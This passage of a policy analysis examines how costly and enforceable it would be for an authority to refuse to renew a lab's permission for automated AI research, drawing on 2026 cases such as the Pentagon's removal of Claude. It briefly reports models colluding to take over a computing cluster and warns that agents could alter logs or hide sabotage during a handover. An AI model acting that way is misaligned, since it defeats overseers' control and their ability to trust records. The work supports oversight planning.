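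Neither explanation applies to a laboratory in 2026. Its agents write most of the code, and they are far more reliable than a chatbot from early 2023. Italy's ban also came only a few months after ChatGPT's release, when almost all of those affected had learned to program without ChatGPT. A small effect on their output therefore doesn't imply that losing its agents now would have little effect on a laboratory. If anything, the Italian programmers resemble the senior researchers who would recover first.

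The study also covers only the first week of a much longer ban, so it can't show whether people's output would have changed by the third or fourth week, or whether those without a VPN would have found other tools.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The Pentagon's case lasted much longer. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Department of Defense and similar agencies six months to phase it out (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In early March the department formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to MeriTalk, the department then had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and military contractors had to certify that they no longer used them.

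Claude had been the first AI model approved for the department's classified networks, and staff had built it into their work. The department had no replacement ready at the time of the order, though it began installing OpenAI's models on its networks within weeks. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later conceded that it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model".

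The military kept using Claude. *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) describes reports that it used the model in operations against Iran shortly after the order banning it. This did not clearly violate the order, which allowed a phase-out. On March 17 the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to another model, according to *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Units with less urgent needs moved faster. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton) reports that by March 20 the Marine Corps had decided against using Claude in Maven, the military's system for sorting and analysing intelligence.

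Forecasts of how long the removal would take varied widely. Michael expected minimal disruption because the other models fitted into very similar workflows. Users inside the department told Capacity (2026) that replacing Claude throughout their work could take up to 18 months. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that both might have been partly right, because technicians can swap one model for another on a classified network in minutes, but people who have learned to rely on the old one need much longer to adapt.

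The department took a little over seven months to stop using Claude. By mid-June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on September 10 Michael put the figure at about 90% and expected to finish by the end of the month. On October 5, news came that the department had stopped using Claude. If the two percentages counted the same things, the first two-thirds of the work took about three and a half months and the last third took nearly four, probably because staff left the most entangled systems until the end.

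The department missed its own deadline by more than a month. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) describes the delay as unexplained, but *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report based on the BBC's coverage, attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude. That explanation fits the slow final stage, and a laboratory would have the same difficulty with programs that other programs depend on.

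Nobody has published a measurement of the losses caused by the change. Michael said it had "been great", that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that they found xAI's Grok far faster than either. But he was in charge of the change and had publicly attacked Anthropic, so he is not a neutral source. According to the filing described by Business Standard, the February order and the supply-chain designation may lead to material losses of revenue for Anthropic.

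One of the officials who spoke to Vincent could do in 20 minutes at home, using a personal Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. The military's unclassified AI platform did not let staff build agents, connect other programs to a model or give it access to their email, and the official did not blame the quality of the government's models for the difference. This is one person's impression of ordinary office work, and a twelvefold difference may well be an exaggeration. Still, it suggests that a rollback to a good chatbot without agents could slow work far more than a switch from one company's agents to another's.

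The exclusion has no end date, and courts have disagreed about it. On August 27 a federal judge in California blocked the wider campaign against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On September 25 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

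When a laboratory tells an authority how long it would need to give up its agents, its estimate may be too long. The people who depend on a tool know best what it does for them, but they may underestimate how well they would manage with something else. In the Pentagon's case, they estimated 18 months, more than twice the real figure. The switch was faster partly because three large companies wanted the military's business and had strong models to offer, whereas a laboratory under a full rollback would have no such alternatives.

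### Rollback depth and duration compared

Nobody in these cases went back to unaided work for longer than it took to arrange an alternative. The table lists OpenAI's two-week pause separately from the hold on its largest run because they ended at different times.

| Case | Rollback depth | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Older models from the same company | 18 days | The government withdrew its order after Anthropic added a safeguard |
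| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release, 2026 | Tighter limits, while other research continued | Two weeks | OpenAI strengthened its security and monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned run, 2026 | Smaller runs only | Until August 28; start date not public | OpenAI judged that its new requirements were in place |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Other AI tools, or ChatGPT through a VPN | About four weeks | OpenAI answered the regulator's privacy concerns |
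| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Other companies' models | About seven months to remove; no end date | Still in force in October |

Laboratories can obey abrupt stops. Anthropic switched off a model on a Friday evening, with no warning and while insisting that the government was wrong. OpenAI paused its riskiest research runs immediately after the incident. Neither company had prepared for either event, so short notice alone is not a reason to think that a laboratory would ignore a refusal.

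Both companies also had an alternative. The Pentagon at first did not, so it needed seven months to carry out an order against a supplier, even though the order came from the president and the administration openly disliked the supplier. If an authority rejects only a laboratory's newest model, the laboratory can still use its older ones, as Anthropic could in June. If the authority rejects every recent model, the laboratory is closer to the Pentagon's position in February, except that no other supplier can provide a replacement.

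A team that loses its newest model loses much less output if it can fall back on an older one, as a rough calculation shows. Anthropic's researchers estimated a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. Suppose a newer model raised that to fivefold. If a team lost the newer model for 18 days and fell back on the older one, its output would drop from five to four times what it would be without AI. That is a loss of one fifth, equivalent to 3.6 days of work. If the team lost all AI for the same period, it would lose four fifths of its output, or 14.4 days. Over a year, the losses would be about 10 weeks and 42 weeks. The June order was therefore a mild test, even if every researcher at Anthropic lost the new model.

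The calculation also assumes that people's unaided output stays the same, but none of the cases tested this. As far as is publicly known, staff at both laboratories could always ask some model to explain unfamiliar code. The cases therefore don't show whether the researchers could debug a large training run without AI, or whether they would get better at it after a month of practice.

People also behave differently when they expect a stop to end soon. A researcher can postpone an experiment for two weeks, tidy up old results or work on something smaller, and the number of experiments at OpenAI in August suggests that many did. Customers can wait that long for a model to return. After six months, researchers would have run out of smaller work, and some customers would have signed contracts with a rival.

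The 2026 stops at Anthropic and OpenAI were short partly because the companies could fix what had caused them. Anthropic trained a classifier against one technique, and OpenAI isolated its workloads from the internet. Engineers can do both in weeks. An authority that refused permission because a laboratory's staff no longer understood their research, or because it suspected sabotage, would have to keep refusing for much longer than those stops lasted.

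## Whether an authority would refuse to renew

The laboratories' own stops in 2026 lasted weeks, and an older model or a smaller experiment could fill most of the gap. A refusal lasting a year would cause far greater losses, and an authority would have to decide that they were justified. It would probably refuse after a serious incident that everyone could see, or if a fallback model limited the losses. If its only evidence was a disputed warning, it would probably renew, especially if the laboratory depended heavily on its agents.

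### How strong the evidence has to be

Suppose that a refusal might avert a harm of size *L*, that the chance of its doing so is *p*, and that the rollback costs *C*. Refusing makes sense if:

*p* × *L* > *C*

The authority therefore has to believe that *p* is higher than *p\** = *C* / *L*.

The values of *L*, *p* and *C* here are illustrative. Suppose *L* is 1,000, in billions of dollars or any other unit. If the laboratory can return to unaided work at a cost *C* of 10, the authority should refuse once *p* exceeds 1%. If growing dependence raises *C* to 100, *p* has to exceed 10%. A 5% chance of averting the harm would therefore justify refusal at the lower cost but not at the higher one, even though the danger is the same.

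*p* is smaller than the chance of catastrophe, because a refusal might not prevent one. If the authority sees a 20% chance of catastrophe but thinks that stopping one laboratory would prevent only a quarter of such catastrophes, *p* is 5%. A laboratory can therefore oppose a refusal without claiming that its research is safe. It can argue that rivals would cause the same harm anyway, which lowers *p*, or that a rollback would ruin the laboratory, which raises *C*.

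Dependence doesn't always make refusal harder to justify, because agents that do more of the research may also be more dangerous. If *L* rises tenfold along with *C*, *p\** stays at 1%. But officials are likely to notice the growth in *C* first, because a laboratory can document much of it with contracts and accounts, while *L* is a guess about something that has never happened.

The authority can also choose how much to roll back. Suppose the harm would cost 1,000, and a full rollback costs 100 and has a 15% chance of averting it, for a net benefit of 50. Falling back to an older model might cost only 20 and have a 12% chance, for a net benefit of 100, so the authority should choose the older model. But if the authority is worried that staff no longer understand the research, an older model might have only a 2% chance of helping. Its net benefit would then be zero, and the full rollback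 would be the better choice.

### How much research a laboratory would lose

Part of *C* is lost research, which can be roughly estimated. If agents multiply what staff produce by *u*, withdrawing the agents leaves 1/*u* of current output. The median estimate of *u* in Anthropic's March poll was about 4, which would leave a quarter. However, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic judged in its August risk report that Claude had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in its models.

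Both figures could be right. Staff in the poll described their own output, while the risk report estimated the pace of research as a whole, which also depends on computing power. A researcher who can write experiments four times as fast still has to wait for chips to run them.

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research has a rough way to convert one figure into the other. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, about two thirds of AI progress comes from better methods and one third from using more computing power to train models. Faster staff speed up only the better methods. If computing power stays the same, the pace of progress relative to a laboratory without AI is:

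pace = 2/3 × *u*^0.55 + 1/3

With *u* = 4, the pace is about 1.75. Withdrawing the agents would then leave progress at about 57% of its current pace, instead of 25%. A six-month lead over a foreign laboratory would last 14 months instead of eight. The exponent of 0.55 is a guess, and Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Those values would put the pace between 1.3 and 2.1.

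Redwood Research also doubts that *u* was really 4. Staff may have meant that their last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, but some of that work was worth doing only because AI made it quick. Redwood's own low-confidence guess for Mythos Preview was about 1.55.

Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, started instead from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge (Kwa 2026). If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and agents helped only with coding, a standard economic model gives a gain of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Kwa found that this result hardly changes whether extra code is a good or a poor substitute for other research work. The quality of the code matters more. If agents use 1.83 times as many lines as people for the same job, and speed up routine code more than critical code, the estimate falls to about 2. Kwa's central estimate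 is 2.5.

Other people who use AI at work also report larger gains in speed than in value. In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimate of the increase in the work's value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew of an earlier trial in which AI slowed developers down by about 20%, although the developers thought it had sped them up by about as much.

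A rollback would also leave staff worse off than if they had never had agents. They may have lost skill, and they would have to spend time maintaining code they did not write. If *k* is the share of skill lost and *m* the share of time spent on unfamiliar code, the output left is:

(1/*u*) × (1 − *k*) × (1 − *m*)

Nobody has measured *k* or *m* at a laboratory, so the table assumes, for illustration, that staff lose 20% of their skill and spend 25% of their time on unfamiliar code. The last column shows the result of Redwood Research's formula before and after the withdrawal.

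| Gain from agents (*u*) | Staff output left, from 1/*u* alone | Staff output left after lost skill and maintenance | Pace of progress left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 15% | 47% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 24% | 58% |
| 1.55 | 65% | 39% | 71% |

On these assumptions, a one-year refusal would set a laboratory back by three and a half to just over six months. The laboratory would count all of that as a loss. An authority that refused because research was moving too fast would want some of the delay, so it should count only the loss to the public, such as a delay to a medical advance.

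A laboratory might also find it awkward to argue that it can't manage without its agents. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take roughly ten times the gain it was then observing, while Redwood Research thinks a gain of about 5.3 would be enough. If Anthropic was right, giving up its agents would have slowed its progress little. A company that used such an estimate to show that it was below a safety threshold could hardly tell an authority that a refusal would cripple its research.

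### Threats that are hard to carry out

An authority could try to discourage dependence by announcing that it will refuse permission when it sees fit, however much this harms the laboratory. *Rules Rather Than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why people may not believe such an announcement. In one of its examples, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it declares that it will not pay for dams to protect them. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they expect that once the houses are there, the government will prefer building a dam to letting them flood, so they build on the flood plain and the government builds the dam. Economists call a policy time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce but no longer the best one to follow when the time comes.

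Governments face the same problem with banks that are too big to fail. They want lenders to believe that a failing bank will not be rescued, but when one is about to collapse, a rescue can look cheaper than letting it fail. In September 2008 the US authorities let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt. A day later, with markets in turmoil, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion. When lenders expect a rescue, they charge large firms less interest, which gives firms a reason to grow.

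A laboratory that expects a review has a similar reason to become harder to interrupt. Suppose *p* × *L* is 50. By spending 5 a year on keeping staff in practice, the laboratory could hold *C* at 40, and the authority could justify a refusal. If the laboratory saves the 5 and lets *C* rise to 60, the authority should renew its permission. This is risky, because an incident that raises *p* × *L* to 70 would justify a refusal anyway, and the rollback would then cost 60 instead of 40. Ordinary cost-cutting can also raise *C* in this way, so an authority would find it hard to prove that anyone had deepened dependence on purpose.

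Shorter terms help only if the authority is willing to act early. If *C* starts at 10 and doubles every six months, it reaches 40 after one year and 160 after two. If *p* × *L* is 50, the authority could justify refusing at the first annual review but not at the second. At the first review, though, renewing for one more year would look harmless.

Kydland and Prescott recommended rules that governments cannot easily change, and an authorization's expiry date is partly such a rule. Congress renewed one American surveillance power, Section 702, in 2012, 2018 and 2024, after the intelligence agencies had come to rely on it. It let another, Section 215, lapse in March 2020 because the two chambers and the president couldn't agree on the terms of renewal. An expiry date can therefore end a permission that the government would not have chosen to revoke, but a determined majority can still renew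 it in time.

### Waiting until the harm is clear

David Collingridge described a related problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Authorities considering automated AI research still know little about the harm it could cause. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, finds good evidence that laboratories are moving quickly towards full automation, but considers the effect on the pace of progress, and the risks that would follow, much less well understood. For example, Anthropic's own index shows capabilities rising faster since its Mythos models, but independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August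 2026.

When *C*, the loss from refusing, is 10, the authority should refuse if *p* is above 1%, but today's evidence may not be good enough to tell 0.5% from 3%. In two years it might be good enough to show that *p* is 5%. If *C* has reached 100 by then, the threshold for refusing will be 10%, and the authority will renew a permission that it should have refused at the start.

Company safety thresholds tend to require evidence that arrives late in the automation of research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. The equivalent threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a superhuman AI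 researcher, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A laboratory at either threshold would rely on its agents for nearly everything, so a rollback would set it back more than at any earlier time.

A laboratory could also become this dependent without reaching the threshold. In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. That makes sense for the company's purpose, which is to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. But if new ideas are getting harder to find and agents are compensating, progress can look normal while almost all of it depends on them.

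### What the companies have promised about halting

Anthropic has already withdrawn one commitment to pause its own development. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the first version of the policy, from 2023, the company would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Semafor reports that the company later dropped the pledge to pause and that a board member described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The company made the change in February 2026, partly because competitors were pressing ahead. This closely fits Kydland and Prescott's account, because the promise to stop was attractive while stopping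 was a distant prospect and became less so as competition increased.

The current policy commits Anthropic to delay its work in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. A pause would set the company back most in a close race. If even one competitor in such a race is careless, Anthropic does not commit to delay, though it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

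OpenAI's framework contains a firmer instruction. If a model reaches the "critical" level in cybersecurity, biology or self-improvement, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard itself, and its leadership can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group. OpenAI can also relax its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. That last condition would permit very weak safeguards if the other developer's were even weaker.

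In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) expects laboratories to change a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act if a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions so far look good. OpenAI's partial pause in August supports the prediction that laboratories will act on plain danger. A company's written threshold may therefore matter less than whether its leaders are alarmed.

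Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not broadly slow development in August, although it had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Staff were making heavy use of an unreleased model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, for coding and other work. Continuing was consistent with the company's policy because the rating was still low, but the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision. The board and the trust that elects most of it must approve only if the argument for continuing relies heavily on the risks that competitors already pose.

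A company judging its own research also bears most of the cost of stopping and only a little of the harm that stopping might prevent. Suppose it would pay 90 of a total cost of 100, and suffer 50 of a total loss of 1,000. If its directors considered only the company, *p* would have to exceed 90 / 50, or 180%, so they would never refuse. If they gave full weight to everyone else, the threshold would be 10%, the same as for society. Anthropic's public-benefit purpose allows its directors to do that, but it can't guarantee they will when a large payment is due.

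### Whether a government would be stricter

A government does not lose the laboratory's revenue, and it has more reason to count harm to the public. It can also stop every laboratory in the country at once. If the chance of catastrophe were 20%, and stopping them all prevented 60% of catastrophes instead of 25%, *p* would rise from 5% to 12%. The government could then justify a total cost of 120 instead of 50, though that total would include the cost to every laboratory it stopped.

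However, governments have their own reasons to renew. They want tax revenue, a military advantage and a lead over other countries. They also get much of their information from the laboratories. If they refuse and nothing bad happens, critics can point to what the country gave up, and nobody can prove that the refusal prevented anything.

The legal form of the power matters too. MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) describes a draft US Senate bill that would let the government go to court to block models that broke its rules, which cover loss of control among other risks. The bill had stalled in July. Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek such injunctions, and pressed for public disclosure of risks instead. Under this bill, the government would have to act to stop a model, whereas an expiring authorization ends unless someone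 renews it. Courts often weigh the hardship on each side before they grant an injunction, so a laboratory could cite its dependence on automated research as a reason to refuse one.

Yet governments sometimes make very costly decisions within days. In March 2020 many of them closed much of their economies to slow the spread of Covid-19. In March 2011, days after the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, Germany ordered its seven oldest reactors to shut down, although no German reactor had failed. None of the seven restarted.

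Japan's response is closer to a refusal to renew. Its reactors had to stop about once a year for inspection and needed approval to restart. After the accident, one reactor after another stopped for inspection and stayed off. By May 2012 none was running, though nuclear power had supplied more than a quarter of the country's electricity before the accident. Heavy dependence did not prevent the refusals, but Japan could burn more imported gas and oil in existing power stations, and it paid a great deal for the fuel.

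In all three cases, a disaster had already happened or was visibly under way. That raised *p* × *L* so much, at least in the public's mind, that governments accepted a burden they would have rejected a month earlier. A laboratory's dependence would therefore give it little protection after an accident that the public blamed on automated research. An authority would find it much harder to refuse renewal on the grounds that staff had failed comprehension audits or that researchers disagreed about a model's intentions, even if the danger was just as great.

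Some people whose work a refusal would interrupt want the government to be able to slow that work. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP also lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the leaders who have suggested they would support managing the pace.

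The letter did not ask for research to stop now, and it did not define pacing. IFP proposes a definition in which the government would identify the automated research activities most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If research crossed a threshold, the government would encourage laboratories to move staff and computing power to safety research or to bringing existing AI to more users. AI could still advance much faster than it does today. IFP warns that without such preparation, public pressure after an incident could lead to a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

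The signatories are also a minority, since Anthropic alone employs about four times as many people. Signing a letter is easy, and some signatories might oppose a refusal that halted their own projects while foreign laboratories kept working. Even so, an authority that refused could better answer the charge that it did not understand the industry, because more than a thousand people working in it had asked the government to prepare for a slowdown.

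## How a refusal could be enforced inside a laboratory

To enforce a refusal, somebody has to define the forbidden work, find every agent doing it, switch those agents off without breaking essential systems, check that the work has stopped, and punish a laboratory that carries on. Anthropic could obey the June order by switching off two models for everyone. A refusal to permit automated research is harder to carry out because it forbids one use of models that the laboratory still sells and uses for other work.

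### Defining the forbidden work

A ban on "AI research by agents" would leave people arguing about what counts as research. An agent asked to make a model run faster for customers, for example, may also make the next training run cheaper. The authority could avoid many of these disputes by restricting what agents can do on the laboratory's computers, whatever the project. It might bar them from changing training code, starting jobs on the research cluster or reading unpublished results. An inspector can check these limits in the access settings without judging what a project is for.

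These limits would block some harmless work, such as correcting a comment in the training code. They would also miss some research, because a researcher could describe a problem to a chat assistant with no access to the laboratory's systems, then copy its answer into the training code by hand. This is far slower than running hundreds of agents, but it may be enough to pass on one good idea.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades enforcement measures by how ready they are. Defining and banning particular kinds of research on algorithms gets a middle grade, meaning it would take significant effort to put into practice. Writing a ban on such research into the specification for a model's behaviour is simpler and gets the top grade. This would be a useful second barrier, but the laboratory writes the specification and could train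 another copy of the model without the ban.

The laboratory also needs to know the definition in advance. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that by mid-October the Trump administration had not published its framework for advanced models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

### Finding the agents and switching them off

No single list is likely to show every agent at a laboratory. The company's directory lists accounts but not everything that runs under them, and an engineer may have let an agent work under his or her own name. Some agents start other agents. A job that runs once a quarter may not appear in a month of logs. The best check is for staff to compare several lists, try to match every request to a model with a known job and a person responsible for it, and investigate any request that doesn't match.

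The records may be unreliable if an agent has misbehaved. In the July incident at OpenAI, several copies of unreleased models worked together to take over one of the company's computing clusters, according to IFP. Investigators who suspect something similar should count requests at the servers that run the models rather than rely on records the agents could have altered.

If the laboratory has time, it can withdraw access in stages. It first stops new agent jobs from starting, then removes the agents' ability to change training code and launch experiments. Staff take over the training runs already under way while the agents can still answer questions about them. The agents lose access to monitoring and security systems last, after the laboratory has moved that work to a fallback model. Revoking every key at once would be quicker, but staff would discover what depended on the agents only as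 it broke.

Shared keys are the most likely cause of trouble. If research agents and a customer service use the same key, revoking it takes the service down, and the engineer on call will probably restore the key. This exception may outlast the emergency, so each exception needs a named owner and an end date. The laboratory could also separate the keys beforehand, as OpenAI began to do in August when it reduced the standing privileges of its programs.

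If a laboratory suspects a model of sabotage, it should cut the model off immediately and accept some damage, because a model that has hidden something could use a gradual handover to hide it better.

### When an expired permission continues

An authorization from a US agency might not end on its expiry date. Under 5 U.S.C. § 558(c), part of the Administrative Procedure Act's general rules for federal agencies, a licence for a continuing activity does not expire while the agency is considering a "timely and sufficient" application to renew it (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*). A laboratory that filed such an application could keep its agents running until the agency decided.

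For example, under the eCFR's *Effect of timely renewal application*, many nuclear licences stay in force past their expiry date if the holder applies for renewal at least 30 days before it. Power reactors have their own deadline. The licence for one reactor at Indian Point, north of New York City, reached its expiry date in September 2013 while regulators were still dealing with objections to its renewal. The reactor kept running legally for almost five years before they renewed the licence.

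The rule removes much of the advantage of an expiring permission, because a slow or divided agency would extend the permission by doing nothing. Congress could expressly exclude authorizations for automated research from the rule and set a date on which they end even if the agency has not acted. An agency might also limit the problem by defining what counts as a sufficient application. If an application had to show that the laboratory had passed comprehension audits of the most important systems, a laboratory that had not passed them might not qualify for the extension.

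Under section 558(c), an agency must also normally tell a licence holder in writing what facts may justify withdrawing the licence, and give it a chance to comply, before beginning proceedings. The agency can skip these steps if the holder broke the rules wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. An agency that suspected sabotage would probably rely on the safety exception.

The section applies only to licences from federal agencies, so a company's board could let its own permission expire at midnight. It also doesn't apply to most export controls, because the export-control statute published on govinfo exempts them, with two exceptions. The Commerce Department could therefore act in June without the usual notice. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

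### How long a court could suspend a refusal

A laboratory can also ask a court to suspend a refusal while judges consider whether it is lawful. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the government acted on February 27, 2026, and a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocked the measures on March 26. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reports that Lin delayed her decision's effect by seven days so that the government could appeal. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* then barred the agencies from enforcing the measures until the case ended or the court ordered otherwise. The order was still in force when Lin ruled in late August. A suspension that long would use up five months of a one-year refusal.

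A laboratory can't count on getting one, though. In April an appeals court in Washington, DC, declined to block the Pentagon's parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

Lin's final ruling shows what an authority needs to prepare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. Its stated concern was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company had no access to the models once the Pentagon had installed them, and could have explained this if asked. Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic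 notice, its unclassified evidence and a chance to reply in writing, because general references to national security did not show a particular need for urgency.

That case concerned retaliation for public criticism, damage to a company's reputation, and its right to compete for government work, so it would not settle a dispute about a research permit. An authority would still be wise to show the laboratory its evidence before refusing, and to record why a shallower rollback would not be enough. Lin criticised the Pentagon for apparently failing to consider less intrusive measures, although the statute it used required it to do so.

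If a refusal is suspended and nothing goes wrong, that can also help the laboratory. Lin refused the government even a seven-day delay, noting that it had obeyed the earlier order for over five months without showing that the order caused any harm. A laboratory could similarly argue that a refusal is unnecessary because its agents have run for five months without incident. This would be weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe, but a judge might find it persuasive.

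Dependence could even keep a permission in force after a court found that an agency had renewed it unlawfully. Courts usually cancel an unlawful decision, but they can leave it in place if cancelling it would be too disruptive. Lin cites an earlier case in which judges did so because cancelling the decision would have been "economically disastrous" and could have caused blackouts. If campaigners proved that a laboratory's permission had been renewed unlawfully, the laboratory could point to everything that relied on its agents and ask to keep them.

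### Whether export law reaches a laboratory's own staff

The June order is the closest a government has come to deciding who may use a model inside a laboratory. It was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but never one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other requires a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

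Lawyers disagree about whether using a model counts as an export. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and reads the answer receives none of the underlying technology. The user never sees the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy. Mayer Brown adds that the Commerce Department's opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote use of software as an export.

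The government would probably reply that users can extract a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. This is a real risk, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the same regulations exclude finished programs from the rule on releases, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from them. The essay also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

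The government has a stronger case for restricting foreign staff who work directly with the weights, because anyone who can copy them has access to the technology itself. A foreign researcher who only sends requests to a coding agent is in much the same position as a customer. Rozenshtein warns that restricting access to the weights could shut out some of the people needed to fix the model. The government dealt with part of this problem on June 26 by exempting Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

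No court has decided whether the order exceeded the government's powers. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion, an American customer of Anthropic, argued in a lawsuit that it did. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. The firm's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* says that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but set no criteria for doing so.

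Even if Commerce is right about the law, export controls are a poor way to refuse automated research. They restrict which people may receive a technology, so a laboratory's American staff could still direct the same agents in the same experiments. To stop that work, the government would need a law restricting the research itself.

### What current law requires of internal models

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both apply to models that a company uses only internally. IFP explains that both laws require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks covering such models, but that neither requires disclosures specific to automated research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident. SB 53 also requires developers to summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. Neither law requires a company to get permission for that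 use, so neither state can refuse it.

The European Union's AI Act applies mainly to models and systems that companies put on the EU market or whose output people use there. It exempts research and development before that point, so it would largely not cover a model that only did research inside an American laboratory. Once a company sells a model in Europe, it may have to assess and reduce serious risks. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the law assumes systems with stable, predictable risks, and that this assumption fits agents badly. The paper also warns that splitting enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office could delay action. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

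The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, another bill in Congress, would cover an internal model that showed, unprompted, that it could materially speed up AI research. These reports would help an authority decide whether to refuse permission, but the reporting duties alone would not give it the power to refuse.

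### Checking that the work has stopped

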